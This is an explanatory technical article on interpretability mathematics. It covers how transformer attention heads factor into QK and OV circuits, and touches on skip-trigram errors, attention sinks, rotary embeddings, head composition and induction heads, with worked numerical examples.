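# The QK and OV circuits of transformer attention heads

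## How an attention head splits into two matrices

The QK (query-key) and OV (output-value) circuits are two matrices that describe how an attention head works inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. The QK circuit determines which earlier pieces of text the head draws on, and the OV circuit determines what the head passes along from them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out this decomposition in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They aimed to reverse engineer language models, as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program.

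Elhage and colleagues started with models that had at most two layers and consisted only of attention. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers and alternated attention with layers of another type, called MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they described this omission as a major weakness of the work.

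### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. At every position in a text, it predicts the next token. The model first turns each token into a vector using the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one column of learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the slot of the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, then $W_E t_i$ is that token's column.

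This column is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. Every layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Layers come in two types. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers as processing information within one position. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one number,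 called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. The small models studied by Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 coordinates, and a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 coordinates.

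### From four matrices to two

The usual account of a head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, shrink a residual vector to the head's own smaller dimension, and $W_O$ expands the result back to full size. Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at the attending position $i$, also called the destination, and $x_j$ for the vector at an attended position $j$, the source. The head then computes:

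1. a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the destination, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at every source;
2. an attention score $q_i^T k_j$ for each pair of positions, where $j$ runs over the current position and those before it;
3. the attention pattern $A_{ij}$, by applying the softmax to each destination's scores so that its weights sum to one;
4. a weighted average of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$;
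5. the output $W_O r_i$.

One obstacle stands in the way of studying a head by itself. The original transformer design stacks the vectors $r_i$ of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. But the large matrix is just a row of blocks, one per head, and block multiplication gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

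Each head therefore has its own output matrix and adds its own output to the residual stream. Engineers prefer the stacked version because one big multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

The rest is substitution. Putting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

$$q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K.$$

For the output, $W_O$ is the same for every source and $A_{ij}$ is an ordinary number, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

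$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The head is now described without separate queries, keys or values. $W_{QK}$ is a bilinear form that takes two vectors, one from each position, and returns a number. $W_{OV}$ is a linear map that takes the source's vector and returns the vector the head would write if all its attention weight were on that source. The only nonlinear step left in the head is the softmax over the $W_{QK}$ scores.

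Notation varies. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses row vectors, which reverses the order of every product. It also divides the scores by the square root of the head dimension, as working transformers do. Elhage and colleagues omit this constant, which makes no difference because $W_Q$ can absorb it.

Elhage and colleagues compress the output formula further, to $h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV}) \cdot x$, where $\otimes$ is a tensor product. If the residual stream is written as a table with one row per position, the attention pattern $A$ mixes the rows in the same way for every column, while $W_{OV}$ applies the same transformation to each row separately. Because they act on different sides of the table, they can be applied in either order. *Understanding the tensor product formulation in Transformer Circuits*, a short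 post for readers confused by this step, works through the algebra and arrives at an ordinary product of three matrices, with the table in the middle.

### A head small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a text has two tokens, the residual stream has two coordinates and the head has dimension one. The tokens' residual stream vectors are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$, and the head's weights are $W_Q = (0, 1)$, $W_K = (2, 0)$, $W_V = (1, 0)$ and $W_O = (0, 3)^T$.

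On the long route, the query at position 2 is 1 and the keys are 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$ and $1/(e^2+1) = 0.119$. The values are 1 and 0, so their weighted average is 0.881, and multiplying it by $W_O$ gives the output $(0, 2.64)$.

The short route starts from the two products:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

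As before, the score between position 2 and position 1 is $x_2^T W_{QK} x_1 = 2$, and the score between position 2 and itself is 0. $W_{OV}$ sends $x_1$ to $(0, 3)$ and $x_2$ to zero, so the output is $0.881 \times (0, 3) = (0, 2.64)$. These two matrices also make it easy to see what the head does. Because of the single nonzero entry in $W_{QK}$, a destination with a nonzero second coordinate attends to sources with a nonzero first coordinate. The single nonzero entry in $W_{OV}$ means that the head triples the source's first coordinate and writes the result into the destination's second coordinate.

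### Low rank and the choice of basis

In a small model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are both 768 by 768, with 589,824 entries each. They hold much less information than that suggests, because each is a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of 64. Its rank, the number of independent directions to which it responds, is therefore at most 64. The destination's residual vector can change in at least 704 independent directions without affecting the score, and so can the source's. Through $W_{OV}$, a head can read at most 64 dimensions of the source's vector and write to at most 64 dimensions of the destination's.

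This is also why nobody runs a transformer in the two-matrix form. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together contain 98,304 numbers, a sixth as many as their product. Elhage and colleagues call the multiplied form horribly inefficient for implementing attention. They use it for analysis, and even there they advise keeping the matrices factored wherever possible.

What the multiplied form removes is an arbitrary choice. Take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, replace $W_K$ by $M W_K$ and replace $W_Q$ by $M^{-T} W_Q$, where $M^{-T}$ is the inverse of $M$, transposed. Every query and every key changes. The product does not:

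$$(M^{-T} W_Q)^T (M W_K) = W_Q^T M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^T W_K.$$

The same holds for the value and output matrices. Replacing $W_V$ with $N W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$ leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged for any invertible $N$. In the small example head above, setting $M = 4$ changes the query from 1 to 0.25 and the key from 2 to 8, and the score remains 2. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, states the QK version in this form and adds that rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, restrict the choice of $M$.

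A single coordinate of a query, key or value therefore has no meaning by itself. If coordinate 17 of some head's keys is large on proper nouns, that is a fact about only one of infinitely many equivalent ways to write down the same head. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, treats these vectors as an intermediate step in multiplying by a low-rank matrix, with no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that the architecture singles out. The neurons of an MLP layer do have a privileged basis, because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Nanda adds that computer arithmetic and the usual training algorithm slightly favour the standard axes, so the claim about queries, keys and values, though mathematically exact, is only nearly true of trained networks.

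*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses the QK and OV products to line up the heads of two separately trained models. Comparing the raw weights would be misleading, since equivalent heads can have very different $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The paper instead compares the products, which it treats as the canonical representation of each head, after rotating one model's residual stream to match the other's.

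The QK and OV products determine what the head computes, but the QK product is not quite canonical, because different QK circuits can produce the same attention pattern. Adding the same constant to all of a destination's scores doesn't change its attention weights after the softmax, so scores can be compared across the sources of one destination but not between destinations.

### From matrices to tokens

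$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ still relate residual vectors, whose coordinates people can't interpret. For a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layer, Elhage and colleagues also eliminate the residual vectors from the description.

Consider first a model with no layers at all. Its logits are $W_U W_E t_i$, which depend on the current token and nothing else. The best that such a model can do is to learn bigram statistics, that is, how often each token follows each other token: "Obama" after "Barack", for instance. Now add one attention layer. The residual stream at position $i$ becomes the embedding plus the output of each head, and multiplying through by $W_U$ gives

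$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j.$$

This is the path expansion of the model. It has one term for the direct path, on which a token's embedding runs straight to the unembedding, and one term per head $h$, so a model with 12 heads has 13 terms. Given the attention patterns, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. (Elhage and colleagues set aside biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling of each vector before a layer reads it.)

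Two matrices describe each head in terms of the vocabulary alone. The expanded OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, shows how much attending fully to any source token raises or lowers the logit of any output token. The expanded QK circuit, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, gives the attention score between every destination token and every source token. These matrices omit position information, which the models also feed into queries and keys. A few heads attend mainly by relative position, for example to the token just before.

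Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "source … destination, next token" with a gap of any length after the source. One of their examples is "keep … in mind". When the current token is "in" and "keep" occurred earlier, a large QK entry for ("in", "keep") directs attention back to "keep", and a large OV entry for ("keep", "mind") raises the logit of "mind".

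Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and found a good deal of copying. Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity to make a token that has already occurred more likely to recur where it would plausibly fit. As a rough test for copying, they looked at the eigenvalues of the expanded OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, and a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. They regard this as good evidence but not proof, since a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower some tokens' own logits.

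### What it means to understand such a model

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so twelve heads with two matrices each have about 60 billion. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model in the way one can understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or know what it means to query a large database. They write that there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but the tables contain far too much for a person to hold in mind without some way to summarise them.

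An entry near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a token pair is unimportant, because another head may already handle that pair. The weights in an attention pattern also sum to one, so skip-trigrams compete for attention, and the effect of each depends on which other tokens are present. *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* describes a one-layer model that computes something no list of skip-trigrams can. One of the framework's authors replied that they had known about this competition but had not realised it could produce such behaviour. The path expansion is exact, so the objection applies only to reading it as a list of separate rules.

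### Earlier work

Elhage and colleagues write that most of their mathematical observations appear, explicitly or implicitly, in earlier papers. The most striking case they name is *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which appeared nine months before their own paper. It merges the query and key weights into one matrix and the value and output weights into another, writes the layer as a sum over heads, and expands a network of any depth into a sum over paths. Each path passes through one head per layer or skips the layer. A single layer with $H$ heads therefore has one path that skips the layer and $H$ paths that go through a head, which are the terms of the expansion above. Ferrando and colleagues credit the rearrangement of the output formula to a 2021 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues as well.

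Dong and colleagues used the expansion to prove that a deep stack of pure attention, with no MLP layers and no residual stream to carry the input forward, very quickly makes the vectors at all positions identical. Their proof required bounds on the size of the weight matrices but did not depend on what any particular matrix contained. Elhage and colleagues describe their own contribution as applying the same algebra to trained models, where they multiplied out the matrices and examined the entries.

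## In what sense the two circuits are independent

Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of tokens to read from as "completely separable" from what a head reads there and how it writes the result. The formula for the head's output gives this an exact meaning. Source $j$ contributes to destination $i$ the vector

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

With the residual vectors entering the head held fixed, changing $W_{OV}$ cannot change where the head attends, because $W_{OV}$ plays no part in computing $A_{ij}$. The destination affects what it receives from a source only through the number $A_{ij}$, so it can scale that vector but cannot change its direction. Two destinations that give the same source the same weight receive the same vector from it.

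In a model with several layers, an earlier head's output forms part of the residual vectors that a later head takes as input, so the earlier head's $W_{OV}$ can change where the later head attends.

### Stronger claims that do not follow

It would be easy to conclude that training shapes the two circuits separately, but it doesn't. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived the gradients for a single head. Let $s_{ij}$ be the attention score, $v_j$ the value vector and $u_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weighted average of values at position $i$. Then

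$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(u_i^T v_j - \sum_k A_{ik}\, u_i^T v_k\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i A_{ij}\, u_i.$$

Training subtracts these gradients, so a score rises when the source's value would lower the loss more than the average of the values the destination currently attends to. The value moves in the direction that lowers the loss for the destinations attending to it, with each destination weighted by its attention to that source. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which attention and values specialise together. Their analysis covers only first-order effects in one head, and they tested it on small synthetic tasks, but the formulas follow from ordinary calculus and hold for any softmax head.

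In standard attention, the key gradient depends on the values because it is computed from the gradient at the scores, which contains them. *Keyless Attention* (2026), which proposes computing scores from the values instead of from separate keys, describes the key and value gradients of standard attention as "fully decoupled". This is true only if the gradient at the scores is taken as given.

Coupling during training does not necessarily leave the finished circuits correlated. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, examined the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found no significant correlation between how strongly a head copies, which depends on its OV circuit, and three summary measures of its QK matrix.

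The circuits may also read the same information, since $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply the same vector $x_j$ and can pick out the same directions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model designed this way, in which one stored vector summarises a block of tokens and "serves as both attention key and value". In effect $W_K = W_V$, so $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ share a factor. Editing that factor changes both circuits, and only $W_O$ can vary without affecting attention.

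One circuit alone is not enough to tell what a head does. Two heads with identical attention patterns can have opposite effects if one raises the logit of the attended token and the other lowers it. Heads can also share the same OV circuit but act on different tokens.

### Freezing the attention patterns

Elhage and colleagues justify studying the circuits separately with a thought experiment. They run an attention-only model on a text, record every head's attention pattern, then run the model again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens (layer normalisation aside), as in the one-layer model. This holds at any depth because a chain of linear maps is linear.

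For that text, each logit therefore splits exactly into contributions from the source tokens, and these can be computed using only the OV matrices and the recorded weights. The argument fails for models with MLP layers, because those layers add nonlinear steps of their own.

The argument doesn't explain why the patterns are what they are, and the frozen model matches the real one only on the text that produced the patterns. In the two-token example worked out earlier, the head gave the first token, $x_1 = (1, 0)$, a weight of 0.881 and output $(0, 2.64)$. Doubling $x_1$ to $(2, 0)$ with the pattern frozen doubles the output to $(0, 5.28)$. In the real head, doubling $x_1$ also raises the score from 2 to 4, which increases the weight to 0.982 and the output to $(0, 5.89)$. The gap is modest here, but it can be much larger when changing a token redirects attention to a different source.

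### Errors that the separation forces

If the destination can only scale what a source sends, some combinations of tokens are out of a head's reach. Elhage and colleagues compare a head's effect to a function of three tokens that splits into two factors:

$$f(\text{source}, \text{destination}, \text{next}) = f_1(\text{source}, \text{destination}) \times f_2(\text{source}, \text{next}).$$

Their example is a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 and "at" gives it 0.4, and that the OV circuit takes "keep" to +6 for "mind" and +5 for "bay". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

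| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| "at" | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The rows are proportional for any choice of numbers, so a head that supports the two real phrases also supports "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Elhage and colleagues found such errors to be very common in the expanded matrices of their one-layer models. They think the arrangement is probably a good trade for the model overall, but they did not measure how much it reduces prediction accuracy. A head's error need not reach the model's output. A second head with its own OV circuit could handle "at bay" separately, and the direct path from embedding to unembedding could lower "bay" after "in" in every context. Elhage and colleagues expected other parts of larger models to partially mask the errors.

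One response is to change the architecture. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes a form of attention that models interactions among three or more tokens, and uses the skip-trigram error to illustrate what this form of attention can represent.

### Resting tokens

An attention pattern gives the weights $A_{ij}$ but not the lengths of the vectors they multiply. The weights must sum to one even when no source token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads then attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so they move almost no information even though the pattern shows strong attention.

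Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the effect in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Earlier researchers had found that many BERT heads attend heavily to [SEP], a token that marks the end of a passage, but that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through the model and computed the length of each weighted vector, $\lVert A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j \rVert$. By this measure, [SEP] contributed little. The rank correlation between the weight on a [SEP] token and the length of its transformed vector before weighting, $\lVert W_{OV} x_j \rVert$, was −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

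They also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight, so this reduction barely appears in the attention patterns.

Elhage and colleagues make a similar correction in their diagrams of value-weighted attention patterns, which multiply each weight by the length of the value vector, $\lVert v_j \rVert$. Kobayashi and colleagues' version is safer, because the length of $v_j$ changes with the arbitrary basis inside the head and the length of $W_{OV} x_j$ does not. Neither length shows what the vector does, because a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the prediction. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports the opposite mismatch, in which tokens with little attention weight have very long value vectors and so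 contribute more than their weights alone would lead one to expect.

In current language models, the resting token is often the first token of the text, and researchers call it an attention sink. Fu, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) that a sink controls the size of the head's output. If the sink's value is zero, the output is $(1 - A_{\text{sink}})$ times a weighted average over the other tokens.

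To test whether the sink's value is dispensable, Fu and colleagues set it to zero in Qwen3-8B. When they did this only in heads that put more than 75% of their attention on the first token, the average score on nine benchmarks went from 70.36 to 70.38. When they did it in every head, the average fell to 64.10, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. Fu and colleagues call this overall drop negligible, but that description fits Qwen3-14B, where the average fell by one point, better than Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the first token evidently carries information for heads that don't use it as a sink.

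In attention sinks, the two circuits also shape each other during training. According to *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), high attention to a token and the shrinking of its value vector reinforce each other. In a small model trained on a synthetic task, both effects disappeared when ReLU replaced softmax, which forces the attention weights to sum to one.

This bears on a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Critics object to treating a token's attention weight as a measure of its importance. For attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that a head's attention pattern can be interpreted directly when the head acts by itself, but that patterns mislead when heads feed into one another. Even within one head, though, attention to resting tokens misleads unless one also looks at the values.

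### What the algebra takes for granted

The competition for attention that complicates skip-trigrams affects every head. If a second copy of $x_1$ is added to the two-token example, two sources have a score of 2. The weight on the original copy falls from 0.881 to 0.468, and its contribution falls from 2.64 to 1.40, even though its vector and the destination's vector are unchanged. The independence claim still holds, because the competition takes place entirely within $A$.

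Many models add learned biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$ to the queries and keys, and the score becomes

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^T W_K\, x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K.$$

The last two terms are the same for every source, so they drop out in the softmax. The term $b_Q^T W_K x_j$ remains, and it changes the score of source $j$ by the same amount for every destination. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that this term is unusually large for the first position. Setting the query biases to zero cut the average attention to the first token from 0.56 to 0.25. Much of GPT-2's sink therefore comes from a term that does not depend on the content of the destination token. Other models form sinks without query biases, so this does not explain sinks in general.

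Some newer designs are not invariant to added constants. DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. Adding a positive constant to all of a destination's scores then increases the sum of its attention weights.

Layer normalisation needs more care. Before a layer reads a residual vector, this step subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues note that everything except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. Leaving biases aside and writing $\widetilde W$ for the folded matrices, the score and the contribution become

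$$\frac{x_i^T\, \widetilde W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{ij}\, \frac{\widetilde W_{OV}\, x_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The factor $\sigma_i$ divides all of a destination's scores equally, which makes the pattern flatter or sharper. It enters the contribution only through $A_{ij}$, so the independence claim still holds. But the frozen-pattern argument now requires freezing the scales as well as the patterns. Folding works well in practice. For models that add a learned vector for each position, Li used folded QK matrices to reproduce the models' own scores to within 0.0001.

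### Rotary embeddings and Bento's invariant

Many current models use rotary embeddings, which split the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score is

$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T R(\Delta) W_K\, x_j, \qquad R(\Delta) = R_i^T R_j,$$

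where $\Delta = i - j$ is the distance between the tokens. A head no longer has a single QK circuit. It has a family of them, one per distance, while $W_{OV}$ stays the same. The independence claim is unaffected, but a single table of token-to-token scores no longer describes where the head attends.

The way a model encodes position also affects the $W_{QK}$ a head learns. Li compared heads that attend to the previous token in seven models. The eigenvalues of these heads' QK matrices had unusually large imaginary parts, characteristic of rotation, in the three models with rotary embeddings but not in the four that encode position in other ways. Seven models is a small sample, but QK matrices with quite different structure can evidently produce the same behaviour.

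Bento asked how much of a head's QK circuit depends on distance, and whether the weights alone can answer this. The measure, $\rho$, compares the part that changes with distance to the part that does not:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal D} \frac{\lVert W_Q^T\, [R(\Delta) - I]\, W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^T W_K \rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\mathcal D$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's maximum text length. With one pair of coordinates and $W_Q = W_K = I$, each term equals $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. The term is near zero when $\theta$ is small and reaches 4 at a half turn. If $\rho = 0$, then for any given input the head's scores are the same at every sampled distance.

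Bento compared $\rho$ with each head's induction score, which measures how strongly the head behaves as an induction head on repeated random sequences. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

| Model | Rank correlation of $\rho$ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
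| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The negative sign makes sense, because an induction head attends to matching content wherever it occurs. But $\rho$ measures how a head can use position, not what it does on a given text. Bento describes a low value as necessary for induction but not sufficient, and in Mistral-7B the ten strongest heads are spread over almost a third of the range. So $\rho$ can narrow the search for induction heads but can't identify them on its own.

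$\rho$ also depends on parts of $W_{QK}$ that only add the same constant to all of a destination's scores, which leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Bento expects weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, to keep these parts small. The tests cover only models with rotary embeddings, no bias terms and at most 7 billion parameters. $\rho$ uses nothing from the OV circuit, so it cannot show whether a head copies what it attends to.

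### Designs that break the separation

The claim that a destination can only scale what it receives depends on the standard design. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) inserts an input-dependent gate between $W_V$ and $W_O$. In its most effective form, the gate multiplies each coordinate of the head's weighted average by a separate number between 0 and 1. If the destination's vector sets these numbers, $g(x_i)$, the effective OV matrix is $W_O\, \mathrm{diag}(g(x_i))\, W_V$, which differs from one destination to the next. In principle, "in" and "at" could then receive different parts of "keep". A gate with a single number per head would only rescale the head's output.

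García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, make the OV circuit depend on distance instead. Their method rotates each value by $R_j$, just as rotary embeddings rotate the key, and rotates the weighted average back by $R_i^{-1}$ before applying $W_O$. Source $j$ then contributes

$$A_{ij}\, W_O\, R(\Delta)\, W_V\, x_j.$$

Two destinations at different distances from a source can give it the same weight and still receive different vectors from it. The attention scores are the same as before, so changing $W_O$ or $W_V$ still cannot change where the head attends.

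DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation for a different reason. Its keys also serve as values, so the rotation applied to them would otherwise leave each token's absolute position in the output. The model therefore applies the reverse rotation to the last 64 coordinates of each head's output.

García-Castellanos and colleagues trained models of 124 million and 354 million parameters with and without the change. At the training length of 1,024 tokens, the change slightly lowered the larger model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.64 to 15.52. At 4,096 tokens, it lowered perplexity from 840 to 311, though both figures are very poor. The researchers suspect that the queries, keys and values behave more consistently at unfamiliar distances when they all rotate together, but have not tested this.

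The weights are harder to interpret because the path expansion is longer. Each head's single term becomes a sum with one term per distance, up to 1,024 terms in these models. With the attention patterns frozen, the logits are still linear in the tokens, but each distance has its own expanded OV circuit.

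## How heads combine: induction heads and later circuits

Elhage and colleagues call it composition when a later head reads what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. The later head reads this output through $W_Q$ in Q-composition, $W_K$ in K-composition and $W_V$ in V-composition.

### What each kind of composition does

Take one head in the first layer, with attention pattern $A^1$, and one in the second, with pattern $A^2$. Let $x_j$ be the embedding at position $j$. Leaving the other heads aside, the second head reads $x_j + z_j$, where $z_j$ is the first head's output:

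$$z_j = \sum_k A^1_{jk}\, W^1_{OV}\, x_k.$$

V-composition is the simplest case. The part of the second head's output that comes from $z$ is

$$\sum_j A^2_{ij}\, W^2_{OV}\, z_j = \sum_k (A^2 A^1)_{ik}\; W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}\, x_k.$$

This has the same form as the output of a single head, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. A model with 12 heads in each of two layers has 144 such pairs.

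The other two kinds affect the second head's attention scores. Writing $W$ for its $W_{QK}$, the score expands into four terms:

$$(x_i + z_i)^T W (x_j + z_j) = x_i^T W x_j + z_i^T W x_j + x_i^T W z_j + z_i^T W z_j.$$

The first term involves no composition, the second is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the fourth uses both. All four go into the softmax, so Q- and K-composition change where the second head attends, and no single attention pattern and OV matrix can represent the two heads together.

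To find out which kinds a trained two-layer model used, Elhage and colleagues compared the size of each matrix product with the sizes of its factors. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W^2_{QK}\, W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^2_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W^1_{OV} \rVert_F},$$

minus the value that random matrices of the same shapes would give. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W^2_{QK}$ instead, and V-composition uses $W^2_{OV}$. The published diagram showed only one significant pattern, in which a single previous-token head fed the keys of several second-layer heads.

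A software bug had distorted that diagram. To save time, the code reordered the matrices inside each product, which preserves the eigenvalues but not the norm. The resulting numbers happened to highlight the composition that induction needs and hide the rest. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

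The bug did not affect a separate test of virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns, measured how much the virtual heads lowered the model's prediction error, and found a small effect. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, partly because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

### How an induction head works

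The second-layer heads in that diagram are induction heads. Given text of the form A B … A, an induction head raises the logit of B. Suppose a story mentions the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens " D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just reached a second "urs".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "ley" attends to "urs" and writes a vector there that marks "urs" as the preceding token.
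2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second "urs", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Its QK circuit gives a high score where the two match, so the head attends to "ley".
3. Its OV circuit copies "ley" into the prediction.

One attention layer is not enough for this, because the key at "ley" would contain nothing about the token before it. The matching comes from the K-composition term of the score, which Elhage and colleagues write as $\text{Id} \otimes A_{\text{prev}} \otimes W$. The first factor, the identity, means that the query uses information from the destination's own position. The second means that the previous-token head's pattern moves the key's information forward by one position. The third compares the two tokens, and here $W$ stands for the whole chain $W_E^T W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV} W_E$. If the previous-token head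 puts all its weight on position $j-1$, the term adds

$$t_i^T\, W\, t_{j-1}$$

to the score between positions $i$ and $j$. Suppose that $W$ gives 8 for two identical tokens and 0 otherwise, and that there are nine positions to choose from, only one of which follows an "urs". That position then receives $e^8/(e^8 + 8)$, or 99.7%, of the attention.

The copying heads of one-layer models depend on learned statistics about which token can plausibly follow which, while an induction head depends only on what followed the current token earlier in the same text. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested induction heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where the learned statistics don't help. The heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. When the current token has not occurred before, an induction head attends to the first token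 of the text.

### Copying and matching in the weights

If this account is right, the OV circuit should be a copying matrix, which raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and $W$ should be the QK counterpart, which gives high scores to identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues checked both with the eigenvalue test that had classed 10 of 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits. The team had first picked out these heads for their large K-composition, but a large matrix product need not have positive eigenvalues, so the test was not circular.

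The caveat about this test is easy to see in a vocabulary of two tokens. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Positive eigenvalues do guarantee that the diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on itself, have a positive sum. Elhage and colleagues describe such a matrix as copying on average. They also considered reading the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit the most, and found no definition of copying that they fully trusted.

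### Induction heads in larger models

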